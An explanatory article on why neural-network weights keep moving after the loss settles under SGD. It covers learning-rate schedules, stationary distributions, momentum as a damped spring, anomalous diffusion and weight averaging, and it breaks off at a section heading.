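# Weight averaging and single-run ensembles of neural networks, and why weights keep moving after convergence

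## What does it mean to say that a trained network has converged?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is a search for weights that make the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The standard search method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusts the weights in many thousands of small steps. People usually stop it once the error has stopped falling, but the weights are usually still moving at that point. Weight averaging and single-run ensembling are two families of methods that use this movement. Both save several versions of the network from late in one training run. Weight averaging merges them into a single network, while ensembling keeps them all and combines their predictions.

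### Training as descent on a surface

It helps to treat all the weights together as one point. The small digit classifier that Lipton (2016) trained in *Stuck in a What?* has 819,557 weights, so every possible setting of it is a point in a space of 819,557 dimensions. Over each point stands a height, the loss, which measures how badly the network with those weights fits the training data. For $N$ examples it is

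$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta, x_i),$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\ell(\theta, x_i)$ is the loss on example $i$. The gradient of $L$ is the list of its slopes, one per weight. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, so a short enough step the opposite way lowers the loss.

Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all $N$ training examples. SGD instead estimates it from a random batch, typically of 32 to 512 examples (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*). The difference between the batch gradient and the exact gradient is called the gradient noise. It averages to zero over all possible batches, but is present in any single step.

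Most recipes add momentum and weight decay. In the notation of Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, with the batch gradient $g_B$ in place of the exact one, each step first updates a velocity $v$,

$$v_{k+1} = \beta v_k - \bigl(g_B(\theta_k) + \lambda\theta_k\bigr),$$

and then moves the weights along it:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\, v_{k+1}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. With $\beta$ and $\lambda$ at zero, the rule is plain SGD, which subtracts $\eta$ times the batch gradient from the weights. The momentum $\beta$ carries part of the old velocity into the new one. At the common value of 0.9, a gradient that keeps the same direction builds up to ten times its size, and one that flips sign at every step shrinks to about half. The weight decay $\lambda$ pulls every weight slightly towards zero. For SGD, this is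 equivalent to adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. The full set of weights after a given step is called an iterate, and an iterate saved during training is called a checkpoint.

### Learning-rate schedules

A learning rate schedule sets how the learning rate changes over a training run. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), varying the rate helps because large steps make fast progress at the start but are too coarse near a minimum.

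A step schedule holds the learning rate constant between abrupt cuts at set times. One image-classifier recipe, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2016) reproduce in *SGDR*, lasts 200 epochs (passes through the training data). It starts the rate at 0.1 and multiplies it by 0.2 at epochs 60, 120 and 160, so the last forty epochs run at 0.0008.

A cosine schedule comes down smoothly. At step $t$ of $T$ the rate is

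$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

which falls slowly at first, passes the midpoint of its range halfway through and levels off at the end. The formula contains $T$, so whoever uses it has to fix the length of the run in advance.

A constant schedule keeps the learning rate fixed throughout training. It is rarely used alone, but it makes up most of the warmup-stable-decay schedule, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the emerging standard for pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model. Under this schedule, the rate climbs briefly from near zero (warmup), stays constant for most of the run, and then drops in a final cooldown. The cooldown typically takes around 20% of training (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning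 Rate Scheduler*). Training can continue from any point in the constant stretch, so researchers don't have to choose the length of the run in advance.

A cyclical schedule brings the rate down and then raises it again, many times over. Loshchilov and Hutter's version runs a cosine to the bottom, jumps back to the top and carries on from the weights it has reached. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, use straight lines instead. Over a cycle of $c$ steps the rate goes from $\alpha_1$ down to $\alpha_2$:

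$$\alpha(i) = (1 - t(i))\,\alpha_1 + t(i)\,\alpha_2, \qquad t(i) = \frac{\mathrm{mod}(i-1,\,c) + 1}{c}.$$

### Two meanings of convergence

Practitioners watch loss curves, and when they say that a network has converged, they mean that its loss and accuracy have stopped changing. Convergence can also mean that the weights approach a fixed point, normally a stationary point, where the gradient of the full loss is zero. Much theory assumes convergence in this second sense, including most analyses of how networks perform on new data, as Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*.

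In practice, the weights usually keep moving after the loss has settled. In networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they move long after accuracy has levelled off. But *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) also reports a case where the gradient does go to zero, in a network that could fit its small training set closely.

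A network with a single weight $w$ is enough to show how a steady loss and a moving weight can coexist. Suppose there are two training examples, with losses $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ and $\frac{1}{2}(w+1)^2$. Their mean is $\frac{1}{2}w^2 + \frac{1}{2}$, which is lowest at $w = 0$, where it equals 0.5. At that point the two examples have gradients of $-1$ and $+1$. They cancel in the full gradient, but SGD with a batch of one sees only one of them. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum, each step is

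$$w_{k+1} = 0.9\,w_k \pm 0.1,$$

with the sign depending on which example comes up. A weight that lands exactly on the minimum leaves it at the next step. Over a long run $w$ sits at a typical distance of 0.23 from zero, and the training loss averages 0.526. That average is as steady as anyone could ask, and $w$ never rests. What has settled is the distribution of the iterates, meaning how often $w$ is found in each place. A distribution that no longer changes as training continues at fixed settings is a stationary distribution.

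Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 brings the typical distance down to 0.07 and the average loss to 0.5025, so the excess over the minimum falls roughly tenfold, in line with the cut. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) proves a general version of this result for bowl-shaped losses. With a fixed step size, the proof guarantees only that the expected loss gets within some margin of the minimum, and that margin is proportional to the step size. Smaller steps also slow the approach to the minimum, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) remarks that the smaller margin may not be worth the slower progress.

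Noise can move the weights around a minimum while the loss stays steady. In a network with many weights, the loss surface can also have directions along which the weights can move with hardly any change in the loss.

### Curvature, basins and flatness

Take a bowl over two weights,

$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10\,w_1^2 + 0.1\,w_2^2\right).$$

One unit away from the bottom along $w_1$ the loss is 5. One unit away along $w_2$ it is 0.05. The bowl is really a long valley with steep sides. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, records this:

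$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian's eigenvectors lie along the two axes, and its eigenvalues, 10 and 0.1, are the curvatures of the loss in those directions. If the valley ran diagonally, the eigenvectors would turn with it, but the eigenvalues would stay the same. For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a million eigenvalues.

Curvature determines how fast the weights approach the minimum. A noiseless gradient step multiplies $w_1$ by $1 - 10\eta$ and $w_2$ by $1 - 0.1\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$ the first weight reaches zero in one step, while the second gets only one per cent closer to zero with each step. Above $\eta = 0.2$ each step overshoots and leaves the first weight farther from zero than before, so the iterates diverge. The steepest direction therefore limits the learning rate, which makes convergence slow in the shallow directions.

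Flatness is how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from a solution. Keskar and colleagues describe a flat minimum as one where the Hessian has many small eigenvalues, and a sharp minimum as one where it has a significant number of large positive eigenvalues.

"Flatness" and "basin" are both harder to define than they sound, as a toy network illustrates. The network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and its output should equal its input. If the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$, every pair on the hyperbola $w_1 w_2 = 1$ gives zero loss. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) studies minima of this shape and finds them flat near $(1, 1)$ and sharp near the axes. The largest curvature is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and 4.25 at $(2, 0.5)$. But the networks at these two points compute the same function and so do equally well on any data,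 which means curvature alone cannot determine how good a network is.

The loss stays at zero along the hyperbola from $(2, 0.5)$ to $(0.5, 2)$, but not along the straight line between them. At the line's midpoint, $(1.25, 1.25)$, the network multiplies its input by 1.56 instead of 1. Researchers have also found curved low-loss paths between separately trained deep networks. If such a path were enough to place two networks in the same basin, nearly every solution would belong to one basin. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) therefore defines a basin more strictly, as a connected low-loss region in which the straight line between two good networks stays at low loss. The formal definition also requires the loss to be nearly uniform inside the region and to rise just outside it.

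### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

Weight averaging takes the mean of several checkpoints' weights and uses the result as one network. Prediction averaging runs each network separately and takes the mean of the outputs, which for a classifier are probabilities. The two methods can give very different results, as in the toy network, where the input and the correct output are both 1.

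| Two checkpoints | Their outputs | Prediction average | Weight average | Output of the weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9) | 1.21 and 0.81 | 1.01 | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | (1.25, 1.25) | 1.56 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the top row, the checkpoints lie on opposite sides of a good solution, and averaging their weights gives that solution. In the bottom row, averaging the weights of two perfect networks gives a network that outputs zero for every input. Weight averaging needs the loss to be low in the region between the checkpoints. Prediction averaging does not need this because it never builds a network from averaged weights.

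Averaging the predictions of $k$ networks requires storing all $k$ and doing $k$ forward passes, or runs of an input through a network, for every prediction. A weight average is a single network, so it needs only one pass, however many checkpoints went into it. This efficiency was part of the appeal of stochastic weight averaging (SWA), Izmailov and colleagues' method of averaging the weights of checkpoints from training with a constant or cyclical learning rate.

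### Measuring a network on new data

People minimise training loss to get a network that generalises, meaning that it does well on examples that were not in the training set. The simplest measure of generalisation is test error, the percentage of held-out examples that the network gets wrong.

Test error takes account only of the class with the highest probability. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes account of the probability $p_i$ that the network gave to the correct class of example $i$. Averaged over $n$ examples, it is

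$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i.$$

Most classifiers are trained to minimise cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, averaged over the training data. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. Language-model papers often report the exponential of this loss, called perplexity.

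Calibration is the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Confidence here means the probability of the top class. To measure the mismatch, they sort predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compare each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE),

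$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. The weighting by bin size stops a bin with a handful of examples from dominating the score, a fault of the unweighted sum that *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes.

Suppose a classifier sorts 100 test images into cats and dogs, and its confidences take only two values.

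| Confidence | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The test error is 28%, and the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$. The classifier is overconfident, especially where its confidence is highest. Lowering its confidences to 0.80 and 0.60 without changing any answers leaves the test error at 28%, reduces the ECE to zero, and improves the NLL from 0.66 to 0.57.

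ECE measures calibration only for the top class, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes is a weaker condition than having every class's probability right. It also doesn't measure how well a classifier tells examples apart. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, a classifier that answers "cat, 0.5" to every picture has an ECE of zero and a test error of 50%.

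## How far do the weights move after the loss has settled, and what drives them?

Kunin and colleagues measured the motion directly, in the paper they first released as *Rethinking the limiting dynamics of SGD* (2021). They took five convolutional networks that had finished training on ImageNet and trained each one for ten more epochs. At every step they recorded two squared distances: $\|\theta_k - \theta_{k-1}\|^2$, the length of the latest step, and $\|\theta_k - \theta_0\|^2$, the straight-line distance back to the network they had started from. The step length stayed nearly constant. The distance from the start kept growing, as a power of the number of steps:

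$$\|\theta_k - \theta_0\|^2 \propto k^{c}.$$

The exponent $c$ describes how much the steps cancel. Ten epochs of ImageNet with batches of 256 images take about 50,000 steps. If every step had the same length and direction, the network would end up 50,000 step lengths from where it started, and $c$ would be 2. If the steps had the same length but independent random directions, the network would end up about 224 step lengths away, the square root of 50,000, and $c$ would be 1, as in Brownian motion. The exponents that Kunin and colleagues fitted differ from 1, which makes the motion anomalous diffusion. It is called subdiffusion when the exponent is below 1 and superdiffusion when it is above.

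Earlier studies had found parts of this. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) tracked networks early in training and found that their distance from the random starting weights grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, which is slower than any power. Baity-Jesi and colleagues borrowed a test from the physics of glasses that measures how far a system moves from its position after a given waiting time. In neural networks, this movement went through distinct phases as training progressed.

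Chen, Qu and Gong (2021), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, measured exponents for those phases. They mainly studied ResNet-14, a small image classifier, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs with plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 1,024. They took the squared distance between the weights at two moments $\tau$ steps apart and averaged it over 1,000 successive starting points. For the first 21,000 steps of training, this distance grew faster than $\tau$ over the longer gaps. Later the exponent of $\tau$ settled at 0.78, so a gap ten times as long multiplied the squared distance by about six. The late motion was still subdiffusive, with an exponent below 1, when they trained for 5,000 epochs instead of 500.

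The learning rate determined how soon the network reached the late phase, and with rates below 0.05 it did not do so within 500 epochs. At 0.001, the early exponent was 2, meaning that the weights were still moving in a nearly straight line. A constant learning rate can therefore produce very different exponents depending on when they are measured. Even the exponent of 0.78 is a rough summary, because when Chen and colleagues computed the exponent locally, it rose above 1 for gaps longer than 532 steps.

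More recently, *Almost Bayesian* (2025) reports the same order of events on a much smaller scale, with superdiffusion early and subdiffusion late, in fully connected networks trained on a synthetic two-class dataset. So there are two facts to explain. The steps keep a constant length, and the distance they cover grows at a different rate than it would if the steps were independent.

### A single weight in a bowl

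Take one weight $w$ in a bowl of curvature $h$, so that the loss is $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$. The batch gradient is $hw + \xi$, where the gradient noise $\xi$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$. A step of plain SGD gives

$$w_{k+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,w_k - \eta\,\xi_k.$$

The first term pulls the weight towards the minimum and the second kicks it in a random direction. Squaring both sides and averaging gives a rule for the variance $V_k$ of the weight. The cross term drops out, because the new noise is independent of where the weight already is:

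$$V_{k+1} = (1 - \eta h)^2\, V_k + \eta^2 s^2.$$

The variance stops changing when the pull removes as much as the kicks add. Setting $V_{k+1} = V_k = V$ and solving gives

$$V = \frac{\eta s^2}{h(2 - \eta h)}.$$

With $h = s = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the values in the previous section's two-example network, this is about 0.053. Its square root, 0.23, is that network's typical distance from the minimum.

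The formula holds as long as $\eta h$ is below 2, beyond which the iterates diverge. For small steps, it simplifies to $\eta s^2/(2h)$, so halving the learning rate halves the variance. Doubling the batch size has the same effect because it halves $s^2$. For a given amount of noise, the weight moves further in a shallow bowl than in a steep one.

The same model shows how far the weight travels. After $n$ steps it retains a fraction $(1-\eta h)^n$ of its original displacement from the minimum, plus whatever the noise has added. In the stationary state, the mean squared distance between its positions $n$ steps apart is

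$$2V\left(1 - (1 - \eta h)^n\right).$$

With the numbers above, the distance is 0.0105 after one step, 0.069 after ten and 0.105 after a hundred. It then stops growing because the two positions are practically independent draws from the same distribution. A single bowl therefore reproduces the constant step length but not the power law that the measured distances follow, because its distances level off after roughly $1/(\eta h)$ steps.

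Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out the version with many weights. They replace the discrete steps with a continuous process,

$$d\theta = -\eta H \theta\, dt + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{S}}\, B\, dW,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at the minimum, $S$ is the batch size, $dW$ is Brownian noise, and $BB^\top = C$ is the covariance of the gradient noise for a single example. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull back to the centre that grows in proportion to the distance. Its stationary distribution is a Gaussian whose covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

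$$\Sigma H + H \Sigma = \frac{\eta}{S}\, C.$$

For a single weight, this reduces to the small-step variance $\eta s^2/(2h)$. It gives 0.05 in the example where the exact answer is 0.053. The difference comes from treating steps as continuous time.

Mandt and colleagues wanted to use SGD to sample approximately, with little computation, from the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over weights. They asked which learning rate and batch size would bring SGD's stationary distribution closest to the posterior. This requires the iterates to stay near one minimum for a long time. Mandt and colleagues argue that they can, because the time a random process needs to leave a basin typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it.

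Researchers still model late training as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) starts from this model to work out what SWA does to a network. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) derives the process instead of assuming it, in the special case of single-layer networks near their fixed points. The pull towards the fixed point is guaranteed only when the information exponent, which measures how weakly the loss depends at first on the direction the network has to learn, is at least three. When the exponent is two, the weights can instead be pushed away from the fixed point. In phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from magnitudes alone, the step size and the noise level determine which happens.

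### Momentum turns the weights into a damped spring

To allow for momentum, Kunin and colleagues use a model with inertia. Eliminating the velocity from the two update rules in the previous section gives

$$\frac{\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k}{\eta} - \beta\,\frac{\theta_k - \theta_{k-1}}{\eta} = -g_B(\theta_k) - \lambda\theta_k.$$

Now let each step take a time $\eta$, and expand $\theta_{k+1}$ and $\theta_{k-1}$ around $\theta_k$ to second order. The two differences become $\dot\theta + \frac{\eta}{2}\ddot\theta$ and $\dot\theta - \frac{\eta}{2}\ddot\theta$, where dots stand for time derivatives, and the equation turns into

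$$\frac{\eta(1+\beta)}{2}\,\ddot\theta + (1-\beta)\,\dot\theta + \lambda\theta = -g_B(\theta).$$

This equation describes a particle with mass moving through a fluid. The mass is $\eta(1+\beta)/2$ and the friction is $1-\beta$, so a larger momentum coefficient $\beta$ means less friction. The gradient supplies the force, and its noise supplies random kicks. Physicists call this an underdamped Langevin equation because it keeps the acceleration term. The usual continuous-time treatment of SGD drops that term on the assumption that $\eta$ is tiny, but this theory keeps it to account for a finite learning rate.

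The shape of the noise also affects how the weights move. If the noise were constant and equally strong in all directions, and the loss had no flat directions, SGD would settle into a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a point falls exponentially with its loss. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that none of these conditions holds for real networks. It describes SGD's noise as uneven across directions and dependent on the current weights.

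Linear regression suggests a better approximation. There, the gradient on example $i$ is its prediction error times its input vector $x_i$. Near the best fit, if the errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and are unrelated to the inputs, the covariance of these gradients is $\sigma^2$ times the average of $x_i x_i^\top$. For a squared loss, that average is the Hessian. So the noise covariance is

$$C = \sigma^2 H,$$

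and the noise is strongest in exactly the directions where the loss is steepest. Kunin and colleagues solve their equation for this case and then carry the solution over to deep networks.

For example, in the previous section's valley, with curvatures 10 and 0.1, plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 spreads the weights about 0.02 across the valley and 0.22 along it if the noise variance is 1 in both directions. If the noise variance instead equals the curvature in each direction, both spreads are about 0.07, so the iterates form a round cloud even though the valley is long. The steep direction has a stronger pull toward the minimum but also stronger noise, and the two effects cancel.

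### The modified loss and the price of speed

With momentum and weight decay included, the stationary distribution for each eigenvector of the Hessian is still Gaussian. Let $\rho_i$ be the curvature along eigenvector $i$, $x_i$ the position along it relative to the minimum, and $v_i$ the velocity. Solving the Langevin equation gives

$$p(x, v) \propto \exp\left\{-\frac{S(1-\beta^2)}{\sigma^2}\sum_i\left[\frac{\rho_i + \lambda}{\eta(1+\beta)\,\rho_i}\,x_i^2 + \frac{v_i^2}{2\rho_i}\right]\right\}.$$

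The part that depends on position is what Kunin and colleagues call the modified loss. The iterates are distributed as if they were descending this surface instead of the training loss. Without weight decay, the training loss's curvature cancels out, so the modified loss curves equally in every direction and the position along every eigenvector has variance $\eta\sigma^2/(2S(1-\beta))$. At $\beta = 0.9$, this is ten times the variance under plain SGD. Weight decay barely changes the variance where the curvature is high, halves it where the curvature equals $\lambda$, and almost eliminates it where the curvature is much smaller than $\lambda$.

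This partly explains how a network can move so far while its loss stays steady. If the cloud of iterates is round, every direction with a curvature well above $\lambda$ contributes equally to the distance between two iterates. Each direction contributes half its curvature times its variance to the loss, so this contribution comes overwhelmingly from the steep directions. In a network with a few steep directions and many shallow ones, most of the movement is therefore along the shallow directions, where it barely changes the loss.

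The second term in the bracket is a penalty on velocity. It divides by the curvature, so fast movement along a shallow direction is much less likely than fast movement along a steep one. Nobody put this penalty into the loss function. It arises because the kicks that create velocity are weak wherever the loss is flat. The variance of the velocity along eigenvector $i$ is $\sigma^2\rho_i/(S(1-\beta^2))$. Since each step is $\eta$ times the velocity, adding up all the directions gives the mean squared step length:

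$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_k - \theta_{k-1}\|^2 = \frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{S(1-\beta^2)}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of all the curvatures. These quantities stay constant once training reaches its stationary state, which is why the networks moved at constant speed. Doubling the learning rate should quadruple the squared step length, doubling the batch size should halve it, and raising the momentum from 0.9 to 0.99 should multiply it by about 9.5.

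### Circulation inside a steady distribution

A stationary distribution can contain steady flow, as long as the flow into each region equals the flow out. On a plot with position along one eigenvector on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical, points in the upper half have positive velocity, so they move right. Points far to the right are pulled back towards the minimum, so their velocity drops and they move down. Points in the lower half move left. The iterates therefore circulate clockwise while their distribution stays the same. Kunin and colleagues call these flows probability currents.

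Whether the circulation shows up as visible oscillation depends on the friction. Each eigenvector behaves like a separate spring with stiffness $\rho + \lambda$. The standard measure for a spring is the damping ratio, the friction divided by twice the square root of mass times stiffness, and here it is

$$\zeta = \frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{2\eta(1+\beta)(\rho+\lambda)}}.$$

When the ratio is below 1, a displaced weight overshoots the minimum and swings back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts, while above 1 it returns slowly without crossing the minimum. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.0001$, the ratio equals 1 when $\rho + \lambda$ is about 26. Weights oscillate along directions steeper than this and are overdamped along all the others.

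| $\rho+\lambda$ | Damping ratio | Return to the minimum after a displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 | swings with a period of about 20 steps |
| 100 | 0.51 | swings with a period of about 71 steps |
| 1 | 5.1 | creeps back over about 1,000 steps |
| 0.01 | 51 | creeps back over about 100,000 steps |

Each swing fades quickly, but new kicks keep starting others. At this momentum, the amplitude of a swing falls by a factor of $e$ every 19 steps whatever the curvature, so a swing in a direction with curvature 100 has only about 2% of its amplitude left after one period.

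In the overdamped directions, the weights take roughly $(1-\beta)/(\eta(\rho+\lambda))$ steps to return. At a stiffness of 0.02, this is 50,000 steps, the length of the ten-epoch measurement. In flatter directions, the experiment ends before the weights have explored their full range, so "stationary" describes the state they would eventually reach.

### How many bowls add up to a power law

The total displacement is a sum of steps, so its mean square depends on how the steps relate to one another. In the stationary state,

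$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_k-\theta_0\|^2 = \eta^2\left[k\,C_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}(k-j)\,C_j\right],$$

where $C_j$ is the average dot product of two velocities $j$ steps apart. If velocities at different steps were unrelated, only the first term would survive and the squared distance would grow in proportion to $k$. Momentum makes nearby velocities similar. At $\beta = 0.9$ this multiplies the squared distance over moderately long spans by 19, compared with unrelated steps of the same length. The pull of the loss has the opposite effect over longer spans, since a weight that has wandered to one side will tend to come back. The balance between the two differs from direction to direction, because each curvature has its own timescale.

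A small example shows how this can produce an exponent other than 1. The example uses plain SGD without momentum, with a learning rate of 0.1 and noise variance equal to the curvature, so that the weights spread almost equally in all directions. One direction has curvature 1, three have 0.1, ten have 0.01, thirty have 0.001 and a hundred have 0.0001. Summing the one-bowl formula over all 144 directions gives the following.

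| Steps | Mean squared displacement | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1.42 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 4.25 | 0.48 |

In each direction, the weights spread like a Brownian particle and then level off. The steep directions level off first, while the more numerous shallow ones are still spreading. As a result, the total spread grows as a power law with an exponent near one half over three orders of magnitude in time, although no single direction follows a power law. The exponent depends on how the curvatures are distributed, and would be lower with fewer shallow directions.

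Chen and colleagues explain the exponents differently. They argue that the loss surface is fractal, and that its roughness at many scales produces the large jumps of early training. In their simulations, a walker on a two-dimensional fractal surface went from superdiffusion to subdiffusion, as the networks did. A walker on a smooth convex bowl had an exponent close to 2, so they conclude that fractal structure is essential. But a walker has an exponent near 2 while it is still rolling downhill, and after it reaches the bottom of the bowl, it fluctuates as described above. Fractal roughness may well matter for early training, but the example with 144 bowls shows that late subdiffusion can occur without it.

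### Testing the theory on ResNet-18

Kunin and colleagues tested their account by resuming training of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11.7 million weights, on ImageNet. They tracked the weights along the first and thirtieth eigenvectors of the Hessian of the training loss. The curvatures in these two directions differ by a factor of about six, so the loss in that plane is a clearly elongated bowl. If the noise were equal in both directions, the trajectory should spread about 2.4 times as far along the shallower one. Instead it was roughly round, as the modified loss predicts.

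The velocities varied more along the steeper eigenvector, as the penalty term implies. In plots of position against velocity, the trajectory rotated at a speed that depended on the curvature. A simple Brownian model would produce none of these three effects.

They then varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time from a baseline of 0.0001, 256 and 0.9, and the measured step lengths followed the formula closely. This is the theory's strictest quantitative test, because the formula predicts how the step length changes with each setting.

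Larger learning rates also lowered the exponents. A larger learning rate makes every step longer, but it also reduces the number of steps each shallow direction needs to reach its full spread. More directions have therefore levelled off by the end of the run, so the total distance is larger but grows more slowly. In the table above, a tenfold increase in the learning rate would have nearly the same effect on the exponent as starting one row further down.

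### Where the assumptions hold

The theory rests on several assumptions, and the ResNet-18 experiments test most of them only through their consequences.

It assumes that the gradient noise is Gaussian. The usual justification is the central limit theorem, since a batch gradient averages over many examples. Training code normally goes through the whole dataset before reusing any example, so successive batches are not quite independent. Some researchers also model the noise as heavy-tailed, with rare but very large values. A heavy-tailed spread of weights would not prove them right, because Jiao and Keller-Ressel's *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* shows that Gaussian noise can also produce one. None of the ResNet-18 tests checked the shape of the noise directly.

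The continuous-time approximation is easier to check, at least for a quadratic bowl, where the exact recursion can be solved. For $\beta = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.0001$, oscillation starts above nearly the same curvature $h$ in both, 26.33 for the recursion and 26.32 for the Langevin equation. The approximation is worse without momentum. The equation then predicts oscillation above $\eta h = 0.5$, but the actual iterates jump from side to side only above $\eta h = 1$. The continuous model therefore suits the settings of these experiments but would be inaccurate for plain SGD with large steps.

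The loss has to be close to quadratic over the whole region the weights visit. Mandt and colleagues make the same assumption, and they also require every curvature to be positive, which rules out flat directions. According to Huang and colleagues, Meterez and colleagues later tested the quadratic approximation on much larger models, in language-model pretraining, and found that it stays predictive over an appreciable part of the run. That supports using the approximation locally, but it doesn't establish that a single quadratic still describes the loss around a network that keeps moving for tens of thousands of steps.

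The noise covariance must also stay constant as the weights move and be proportional to the Hessian. A constant covariance is plausible when a small learning rate keeps the weights in a small region. Proportionality has been derived for linear regression but not for ResNet-18. Kunin and colleagues present the quadratic loss and the noise structure as strong simplifications for deep networks, and they test the resulting predictions instead of arguing that the assumptions are true.

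The round trajectory is good evidence for proportionality along the two plotted eigenvectors. But both are among the thirty steepest of the network's millions of directions, and most of the distance probably accumulates in the shallow ones. Oddly, the assumption of proportionality implies that a perfectly flat direction would receive no noise, so the weights could not diffuse along it.

In the same paper, Kunin and colleagues found that the exponent rose when they fitted it over longer runs, which is hard to explain with a collection of bowls. In a bowl model, behavior in the shallow directions depends mainly on the product of the learning rate and the number of steps, so if a larger learning rate lowers the exponent, a longer run should lower it too. Chen and colleagues' local exponent also rises at long gaps, reaching values above 1 that bowls without momentum cannot produce.

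A slow, steady drift would account for both findings. The squared distance covered by a drift grows as the square of the number of steps, so the drift can be much smaller than the random motion in a short run and much larger in a long one.

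## Do the weights circle one point, or are they going somewhere?

A slow drift would affect weight averaging. If the iterates fluctuate around a fixed centre, averaging largely cancels the fluctuations and gives a point near that centre. But if the centre itself moves, the average lags behind it, close to where the centre was partway through the averaging.

Distance from the start is a poor guide to which of these is happening. In the ImageNet runs of Kunin and colleagues, 50,000 steps in random directions with momentum 0.9 would take the weights about 975 step lengths from the start if nothing pulled them back. A steady drift of 2% of a step length per step would take them 1,000 step lengths. After 5,000 steps, the random motion would have taken them about 308 step lengths from the start and the drift 100, so the drift could easily go unnoticed in a short run.

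### When should the distance stop growing?

The previous section's formula implies that the distance along each direction of a fixed bowl levels off after roughly $(1-\beta)/(\eta(\rho+\lambda))$ steps. The following values are for the ResNet settings, with a learning rate of 0.0001, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0001.

| Curvature plus weight decay | Steps to level off | ImageNet epochs | Share of the final squared distance after ten epochs |
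|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.02 | 50,000 | 10 | 63% |
| 0.002 | 500,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

The last row is a perfectly flat direction, where the only pull comes from weight decay. For the VGG networks in the same experiment, Kunin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times smaller, so a direction needs a curvature of at least about 0.2, rather than 0.02, to settle within ten epochs. A power law over ten epochs therefore does not show that the weights would keep travelling forever, because a fixed bowl with many shallow directions would produce one too. Ruling out such a bowl from distance alone could take thousands of epochs.

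The fitted exponent rises in longer runs, which is better evidence against a fixed bowl. In ResNet-18 it rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Kunin and colleagues suggest that the squared distance may be a sum of several power laws, in which the one with the largest exponent dominates in long runs. One of these power laws could come from a steady drift.

### Closed loops

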